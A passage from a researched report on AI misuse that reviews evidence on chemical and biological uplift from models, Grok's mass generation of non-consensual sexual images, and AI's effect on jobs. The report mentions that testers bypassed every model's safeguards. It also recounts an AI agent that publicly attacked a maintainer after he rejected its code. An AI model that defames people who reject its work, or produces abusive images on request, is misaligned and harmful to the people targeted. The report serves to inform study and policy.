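The OPCW's advisers accept part of this argument. They write that specialised AI tools for planning how to make a molecule can already lower technical barriers and save time, and that vendors offer some of these tools with little or no check on who uses them. But they also list obstacles other than planning, and software that suggests a procedure doesn't provide the ingredients or make them safe to handle.

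The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured the advisory skills more directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in chemistry and a similar number in biology, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models beat the biologists' score by about 60%, which would put them at roughly 61%, and were quickly approaching the same margin in chemistry.

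Every leading model the institute now tests also outperforms experts at troubleshooting experiments. In mid-2025, models first beat the experts at doing this from photographs, such as a picture of a novice's equipment. This is much closer to tacit knowledge than exam questions are, and it weakens the argument that a chatbot can only repeat textbooks. But the institute wrote its questions to include the relevant details, and a beginner in a laboratory may not notice those details or know that anything is wrong.

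Automated laboratories might eventually do some of the practical work. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. The OPCW's advisers cite a count of 15 organisations that run such laboratories. They also describe "self-driving" laboratories, in which software chooses the next experiment based on the last result. Someone who combined these laboratories with AI planning tools could in principle have a complex molecule made without handling chemicals or equipment. Inspectors who look for suspicious chemical purchases would then see only part of the activity.

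An attacker who used such a laboratory would also depend on a company that can check customers' identities, screen their requests and keep records. The advisers think automated laboratories are still mostly a tool of advanced research, though they are becoming cheaper and easier to use. For now, a cloud laboratory with reasonable checks looks like a poor place to make a weapon, but the danger will grow if some providers skip those checks.

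### What OpenAI tested, and what it didn't

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model's reasoning version as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The GPT-5 system card describes the threshold for this rating as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but judged that it was close to being able to. It applied the safeguards for the "High" rating anyway, mainly so that they would be in place before later updates made the model more capable.

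The rating covers both chemistry and biology, but all five of the tests OpenAI lists for it are biological. OpenAI explained that it gave priority to biological tests, and used them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones.

GPT-5's results on these tests were mixed. All the models that OpenAI tested beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on 350 questions about troubleshooting work with viruses, but fell short of the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI built another test from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that weren't available online. GPT-5 scored highest, but beat o3 by only one percentage point. SecureBio, an outside group that specialises in biological risks, found that a version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful was about as capable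 as the same version of o3. With its safeguards in place, GPT-5 refused every request in SecureBio's longer tests.

OpenAI's reason for testing biology first is sensible, but it doesn't show that the results carry over to chemistry. A pathogen can multiply, so a person who grows it may need very little to begin with, whereas a chemical attacker has to make every gram the attack will use. Making larger batches, handling corrosive or poisonous materials and releasing the product are therefore major problems in a chemical attack, and questions about virus experiments barely cover them. OpenAI's tests can't show whether a model is better or worse at chemistry than its biology scores suggest.

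Microsoft's testers included chemical weapons among the many harms they examined. They found GPT-5 safer than o3 in the broader group of severe risks, but they judged how the model responded to hostile users and did not separately measure its skill in chemistry.

This gap affects knowledge of the risk more than it affects the precautions, because OpenAI's safeguards covered both biology and chemistry. It would matter more if a developer used good biology results to justify leaving out chemical safeguards.

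More than a year later, developers were still testing chemistry less thoroughly than biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the model's biological risk with a range of tests, including a study of how much it helped people. For chemistry, the report gives scores on a public multiple-choice test. The models compared got between 58.6% and 78.2% of the answers right, where random guessing would get 25%. The report notes that a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model could help someone make or use a weapon.

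### A trial with would-be chemical attackers

The most informative uplift trial for chemical weapons so far comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people to write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ("CBRN"). They used an unreleased model, which they don't name.

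The chemical part had 137 participants. Each had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but none had finished a degree in the field. The researchers asked them to play a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties, and told them which agent and target to plan for. Of the participants, 45 wrote plans with the model's help, and 47 had only an ordinary search engine. The other 45 used the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then graded each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

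Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan. The model gave no material uplift for chemical weapons. The experts found no improvement in the science of the chemical plans. When people revised an existing plan with the model, the experts did find some improvement in operational matters, such as carrying out the non-scientific steps or avoiding the police, but it did not meet the threshold. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters in response, and the uplift did not appear when the test was repeated.

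The participants' plans didn't improve even though the graders judged the model's instructions to be at expert level in 69% of the chemical cases. Either people could find much of the same material with a search engine, or they couldn't turn good instructions into a better plan. A developer who looks only at the quality of a model's answers can therefore overestimate how much the model helps.

In biology, the figure for expert-level instructions was only 19%. A biology test would have been a very poor guide to this model's knowledge of chemistry, which is a reason to doubt OpenAI's practice of using biology tests in place of chemistry tests. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers should test each field separately.

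Their negative result is only partly reassuring. A model that helped people in only one of the two ways would not meet their definition of material uplift, however useful that help was. With groups of about 45 and strict corrections for the many comparisons, a moderate effect would also be easy to miss. Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome, although it did publish an unwelcome finding about radiological weapons. Most importantly, nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked.

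### Biology on a screen and at the bench

Researchers have studied biology more, and have watched novices do real laboratory work on harmless stand-ins. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, with no teacher or written procedures. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous questions. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended.

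Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models may have helped with parts of it. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

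The range is wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out that models more than doubled a novice's chance of completing the series. The trial is stronger evidence that the work is hard for beginners than that models don't help them.

Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, both of which are hard to explain in text.

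Models helped far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using models were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

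The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write a procedure for recovering a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. Anthropic's own trials in 2025 also found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants.

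| Trial | Field | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Chemical weapons, written plans | 137 | Search engine | No material uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | Biology, laboratory work | 153 | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology, work on a computer | 57 | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate |
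| UK AI Security Institute | Biology, written procedures | Number not given | Internet alone | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible procedure |

In biology, the models of 2025 made novices much better at answering questions and writing procedures, but hardly more likely to finish long laboratory tasks. The chemical trial doesn't quite fit this pattern, since the model gave little help even with writing. This may be because its participants had to plan an entire attack, from buying materials to avoiding the police, while participants in the other trials had narrower tasks with clearer answers. No trial in the table had novices do laboratory chemistry.

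The UK AI Security Institute is more impressed by the help models give with laboratory work. In its own unpublished studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Without figures for a comparison group, it's hard to tell how much the model contributed. More determined people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between model use and success in the cell-growing task and didn't find one.

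These results are also getting old. The biology trials used models from around mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Novices have also had another year to learn to use models. The trials are therefore better evidence of where models helped and where they didn't than of the most that models can do now.

### Would a trained group gain more than a novice?

The trials mostly study beginners because developers' safety policies focus on them. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with moderate or advanced training. But the members of Aum who made its nerve agent could already run a laboratory and understand a technical answer, and they failed at scale, purity and delivery.

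A group like Aum, which had its own chemists, might well get more from a model than a novice would. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and fit good advice into work they already know how to do. A novice who follows one bad suggestion may lose a week without finding out why. If this is right, a trial with novices could show almost no uplift from a model that would have been useful to Aum's chemists. This difference between experts and novices would also support Transformer's view that the danger is a malicious expert who needs help with one part of the job, over Carlini's view that it is an ordinary person who needs help with nearly all of it.

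There are far fewer trained chemists than novices, though, and they need less basic help. A model's total effect therefore depends on how many attackers of each kind there are and how much it helps each kind. The published trials give figures only for novices.

### Have attackers used AI?

In their discussion of how people might misuse AI to make toxic chemicals, the OPCW's advisers cite Urbina's experiment and describe possible dangers, but they give no example of a real attack and don't estimate how likely one is. They conclude that some AI tools could let people design harmful chemicals faster or with less expertise, and that the organisation should keep monitoring the technology because any single assessment will soon be out of date.

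Attackers have consulted chatbots about other weapons. Police in Las Vegas said in January 2025 that a man who blew up a rented truck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. If so, the model may have saved him some time without giving him a new capability. We can infer little from this case about nerve agents, which are much harder to make than a simple explosive device.

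No known chemical attack has involved help from AI, but that isn't strong evidence of safety, because chemical attacks were already very rare before chatbots existed. Investigators also might not find out that an attacker had used a model, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computer.

The OPCW's advisers recommend that the organisation draw up a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of requests to chemical planning services, to help governments recognise misuse. They also want it to track the companies that sell these services and encourage them to check their customers.

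Checks by the companies that run chatbots are less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best defences had improved greatly. One of its experts took ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. Protection was often much weaker against harmful requests outside biology. If that applies to chemical requests, developers have tested and defended their models least well in the field where an attacker could use a known agent and would not need to invent one.

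## Harassment: abuse that AI makes cheap

Harassment is common and a single act of it seldom kills anyone, unlike chemical attacks, which are very rare but could each kill many people. As with fraud, AI increases the number of attempts more than the skill behind them.

Twenty years ago, making a fake nude picture of a colleague took editing software, some practice and an evening. AI tools removed the need for practice, but *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that remained: finding a suitable tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. Each step took effort and gave the abuser a chance to reconsider. The social network X then reduced the four steps to one by letting users ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit pictures in public replies.

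AI can also make abuse more personal. A language model can use what someone has posted online to write a threat that mentions their street or their child's school. It can write a thousand such messages, each worded differently, so that one person's abuse can seem to come from many people.

| Kind of harassment | Least AI it needs | What the AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised fake images | An image generator | Realistic pictures without any editing skill |
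| Threats and impersonation in writing | A language model | Personal details, or an acquaintance's way of writing, in every message |
| Coordinated campaigns | A language model connected to many accounts, or agents | Many apparent strangers who reply and adapt |

None of these requires a general system. The evidence is much better for images than for the other two, largely because researchers can count images on public websites but can't see most private messages.

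### How many people it happens to

*Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on how investigators handle abuse cases, cites a survey of 16,000 people on image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual pictures of someone without their consent. In the survey, 22.6% of participants had experienced it at some point, including 33% of those under 35 and 38.5% of LGBTQ+ participants. These figures include real photographs, so they mostly measure a problem that existed before AI.

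The figure is lower for AI-made images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true share is probably higher, since people can report only the images they know about. The survey was also done before Grok's image editing became widely used.

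Many of the abusers know their targets. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read 1,000 opening posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual material. Of these posts, 86.1% asked for sexual fakes of real people. The posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

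### Four counts of Grok's images

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. Many users had asked it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis.

Several groups tried to measure how much of this was sexual. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected images as the surge began and published its results in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported one count by The New York Times and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, after X imposed restrictions.

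| Who counted | Period | Sample | What they counted | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | About 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

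The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and staff then checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million such images in the nine days. CCDH extrapolated from its random sample and estimated just over three million. Its total is larger partly because it included men and children and counted anybody in underwear or swimwear.

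Neither total is a count of victims, because CCDH's definition would include Musk's picture of himself and neither group could establish who had consented. But AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, that most of the people in minimal clothing were women, and that most of the requesters appeared to be men. A large share of the images therefore probably showed women who had not agreed to them.

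CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from them a total of more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age.

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 40 times as many items in nine days, though a picture takes less work to make than a video.

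X limited image generation to paying users on about 8 January, and the following week it said it would no longer let Grok's account put real people in revealing clothing. According to AI Forensics, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The company could evidently have prevented much of the abuse earlier. Users had been able to get the images simply by asking for them. Grok's separate app and website kept producing sexual images in private.

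The later figure of 3% can't be compared directly with CCDH's 65%. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had produced it. They used an AI model to flag 2,643 likely cases, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. They left out 1,436 conversations whose images they could no longer retrieve, perhaps because someone had removed them. If all of these had been abusive, the share would have been nearly 6%.

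Most of the confirmed requests involved more than one kind of change, such as opening a shirt, making a dress transparent or altering a pose. Some edits would look innocent on their own, so a filter has to check the picture and earlier messages as well as the latest instruction.

A few people were responsible for much of the abuse. Nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases, and the 170 who made more than one request accounted for 56%. Suspending repeat offenders could have prevented a lot of the abuse, if they hadn't come back under new names.

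### GPT-5's refusals

GPT-5 performed well on most of OpenAI's tests for abusive text. In one, OpenAI combined requests for abuse, disinformation and hate with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5's reasoning model responded safely 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.5% for o3. The fast model did so 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

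A harder test used long conversations that resembled real use. The fast model did slightly worse than GPT-4o on threatening harassment and also did worse on threatening hate speech, but only the drop on hate speech was statistically significant. OpenAI said it would work on both. Microsoft's testers also tried targeted harassment, and rated the reasoning model safer than o3 in the broader group of harms that included it.

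These tests evaluate what the model writes, but harassment, like phishing, can consist of text that is harmless on its own. Three hundred messages from different accounts asking why someone hasn't replied would frighten most people, even though a single one wouldn't.

A harasser can also use tools other than GPT-5. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found 156 small add-on files on 4chan that adapt an image generator to produce pictures of particular people, in this case 141 female celebrities. On Reddit they found links to 54 commercial "nudification" apps, which edit photographs to make people appear naked. GPT-5's refusals don't affect people who use these tools. A mediocre model is good enough for harassment, so the amount of abuse depends more on the most permissive tool than on the most careful one. Refusals matter more for weapons, where an attacker may need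 one of the few most capable models.

### An agent that attacked a programmer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that the contribution was clearly the work of an AI, and Shambaugh turned it down. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused him by name of prejudice. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post also accused him of "gatekeeping", and that the technology site Ars Technica later withdrew its own report on the affair because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

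Nobody knows for certain how far a person directed the attack. Shambaugh showed on his blog, The Shamblog, that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. The pattern suggests that software was running the account, but a person could still have given it an instruction just before it published the post.

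The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator denied suggesting the post or reading it before publication. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want". The Decoder blames the agent's aggression on a plain-English file describing its personality. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running until six days after the post.

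The operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. 404 Media also warns that people have posed as AI agents before, on a social network meant for agents. Even if the operator's account is true, a person gave the agent its personality and didn't supervise it, so the case isn't clearly either misuse or misalignment.

The attack matters to its target mainly because it took so little effort. Shambaugh coped with it, but he wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready". It involved one agent and one post, and the evidence that agents could run a whole campaign is indirect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July divided up their work in much the way a campaign would require.

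### An old harm in larger amounts

One objection is that this abuse isn't new. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that people made humiliating sexual pictures of others with caricature, darkroom tricks and Photoshop long before AI. The most common perpetrators of image-based abuse are current and former partners, according to *Traces of Abuse*, and their motives didn't come from software. On this view, the law should punish the abuse largely regardless of the tool used.

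That is right about motives, but it understates the burden that a larger volume of abuse puts on victims and moderators. Suppose a victim needs ten minutes to find and report each picture. Five pictures would take less than an hour, but 500 would take 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. The platform's moderators would face the same increase. Reporting worked badly even before the surge. Fontana and colleagues cite an experiment in which X removed nothing within three weeks when images were reported as non-consensual sexual content, but removed images quickly after copyright complaints.

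AI also widens the range of victims by making convincing fakes easier to produce. When such fakes took skill to make, a celebrity was a more likely target than a classmate. Schools now report that pupils use nudification apps on one another, mostly on girls, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fontana and colleagues classed nearly a quarter of Grok's targets as private individuals, but that figure is rough because the model they used identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

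Harassment is widespread but not catastrophic. It doesn't cause mass death or the loss of human control, so someone who cares only about those outcomes can reasonably leave it out. People who hold the misuse-and-disruption worry include it because it seriously harms a great many individuals. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, in which the harms went well beyond immediate distress and included isolation and broken relationships. The abuse on X has already happened, so this part of the worry doesn't depend on a forecast, whereas experts can still argue about whether a chatbot will ever help someone make a nerve agent.

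### Laws against the images and the tools

The American Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made by AI. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, a duty the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing in May 2026. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain on an FTC website if a platform misses the deadline. The FTC also wrote to 12 websites, including providers of nudification tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission assessment of compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Its warning letter mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

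Early evidence on the law is discouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined three sites where people share or request sexual fakes, from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill in late April 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. To estimate what would have happened without these events, they combined other pornographic sections of each site into a baseline whose activity had closely tracked the section for fakes before the vote, then compared the two afterwards. On one site, the section for fakes received about 737 more posts a week than the baseline predicted, and 4chan's request board received about 3,300 more. The third site had a clear rise in images tagged as AI-generated, but no significant change in those tagged as fakes or celebrities.

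This doesn't mean that the law caused more abuse, because people who had used MrDeepfakes needed somewhere else to go, and on the first site the rise began in March, before the vote. The study shows that the prospect of a criminal ban didn't noticeably deter people on these sites. It can't show whether forcing platforms to remove images works, because its data end eight months before the FTC began enforcing the removal duty.

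Removal also comes after the harm has begun, and it depends on the victim finding the picture. The European Union has instead banned AI systems sold for the purpose of making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The requirement for preventive measures matters more for a product like Grok, which has many other uses. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

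A ban on nudification tools has to distinguish them from ordinary image editors. Minnesota passed its own ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Even a well-drafted ban would be hard to enforce against someone who already has an image generator and one of those 4chan files on their own computer.

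## Job loss: forecasts, capabilities and the labour market so far

Job loss is easier to measure than harassment because payroll companies and statistical agencies continually count workers. They now have more than three years of figures since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

So far, these figures show young people having trouble starting office careers, but no general loss of jobs. They mostly cover a period, now over, when AI could finish very little paid work by itself.

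### Why losing tasks needn't mean losing jobs

A job is made up of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases customers who pay late and explains the accounts to the owner. If entering invoices fills half the week and software takes it over, one bookkeeper can do the work of two. Whether the second one loses their job depends on more than what the software can do. The software has to be cheaper than a wage, including the cost of its mistakes, and the employer has to reorganise the office around it. The firm may also win enough new business to keep both people busy.

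Researchers call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do or speed up much of its work. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for example, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Such a measure covers only what is technically possible and leaves out cost, adoption and demand.

Growth in demand can offset job losses from AI. If AI saves a share *s* of the labour in each unit of output, and the number of units sold grows by a share *g*, the number of jobs changes by a factor of (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*). Suppose AI cuts the labour in each translated page by 30% and the price falls. If customers buy 20% more pages, the number of translation jobs falls by 16%. If they buy 43% more, it stays about the same, and if they buy twice as many, it rises by 40%.

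People can also move into work that didn't exist before, as they did after earlier inventions. That would not help if AI could do the new work too, though such a system would be close to general. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) compares the replacement of workers with rising demand for labour and concludes that nobody can yet tell which effect is larger, partly because firms' use of AI is still modest.

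### Acemoglu's modest estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known modest forecast that year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu used a version of a result called Hulten's theorem, which reduces the calculation to one multiplication:

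productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the share of tasks comes from two earlier studies. One rated about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, and the other found that 23% of such tasks would be worth automating. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. A total of 0.66% therefore implies an average saving of about 14% on those tasks.

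According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu expects AI to add 1.1–1.6% to GDP over the decade. He thought even his upper estimate of the productivity gains might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

All three inputs are now out of date. The exposure ratings date from 2023, when language models mostly handled text and acted only when prompted. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a single-purpose system. A firm can now use one general-purpose model for many tasks. The 14% reflects people working somewhat faster with early AI tools, whereas an agent that finishes a whole project can save much more time.

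If instead 40% of tasks were exposed, half of those were worth automating and the average saving were 30%, the gain would be 6%, about nine times Acemoglu's figure, and AI would affect a fifth of all work. These inputs are invented, but none is outlandish for the models of late 2026. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different main objection, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels.

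Many people could lose their jobs even if productivity rose only a little. If a firm replaces a clerk who costs $40,000 a year with software that costs $36,000, it saves only 10%, but the clerk is still out of work. Acemoglu's estimate is reassuring about jobs mainly because it assumes that AI will affect little work, and newer models have made that assumption doubtful.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects far more disruption. In May 2025 he warned that AI, in Axios's wording, "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment of 20% would approach the rates of the 1930s, and it would also affect people's political power.

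Amodei was giving a judgement in an interview, not the result of a model, but we can work out roughly what would have to be true for him to be right. Suppose AI could do 80% of entry-level office work, 80% of that were worth automating, and 80% of employers made the change in time. About half of the work would then disappear (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), unless new demand replaced it. Acemoglu put the first two shares at 20% and 23% for the whole economy.

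Amodei sells the technology, which gives him a reason to exaggerate its power, although predicting mass unemployment is an unusual way to promote a product. His range runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and the early date has passed without job losses on anything like the scale he predicted.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

When Amodei made his forecast, AI agents could do very little of this work unaided. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that human professionals, mostly Upwork freelancers, had already completed. The projects covered 23 kinds of work, including game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had cost more than $10,000.

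Each agent received the original brief and files. Human evaluators compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the professional. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or about 6 of the 230 projects that the researchers kept private for scoring.

Thirteen months later, the best agent could do about 95. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

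This doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people or whose results take time to judge, and many employees spend much of their week on such work. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, whereas in an office somebody has to work out what needs doing. On the other hand, the researchers excluded back-end programming because it was hard to evaluate on their platform, and agents are good at programming.

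An agent's success rate can rise for a long time before it makes any difference to employers, and the difference can then be large. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and trying an agent first costs $50, mostly for someone's time to check the result. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5%, the client spends $245 on average. At 21% the average is $208, still more than the freelancer's fee, and at 41.3% it is $167. The agent breaks even at 25% in this invented case, so an eightfold improvement from 2.5% to 21% would not have taken any work from freelancers.

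### Young workers on American payrolls

In the most closely watched employment study, Stanford's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared workers of different ages.

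They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in those two groups rose by about 10%.

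Nearly half of the 19% comes from growth elsewhere that exposed occupations missed, so it isn't the share of young workers whom AI has put out of a job. Few of the people affected lost a job, because firms mostly hired fewer newcomers. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or be dismissed than before, and their pay didn't fall noticeably.

The strongest sign that AI is involved is that employment trends differ with how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. It didn't fall in the same way where they mostly work with the model, and that kind of use was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. One possible reason is that a model can replace the textbook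 knowledge a graduate brings, but not what an experienced colleague has learnt on the job.

Another American study, by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), compared firms instead of occupations, using the CVs of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. It counted a firm as an adopter once the firm advertised for staff to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters then fell sharply relative to other firms, again through slower hiring, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms that are already reorganising to need fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt AI.

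### Interest rates, over-hiring and other suspects

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing costs more, firms hire less, which hurts people without a job most. According to Fortune, economists at Google attributed the Stanford result to interest rates. Other critics pointed out that technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and were bound to cut back.

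Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between the two groups.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How often people do it from home | 15.2 points |
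| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, because the occupations that rates affect most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. But the gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

Over-hiring in technology can't explain much of it either. The gap barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, and is only slightly smaller when technology firms are. Exposed occupations in general did boom early in the pandemic, with young people's employment in them rising by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and by November 2022 the two groups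 were back to roughly where they had been before the pandemic. The other 17 points came after that.

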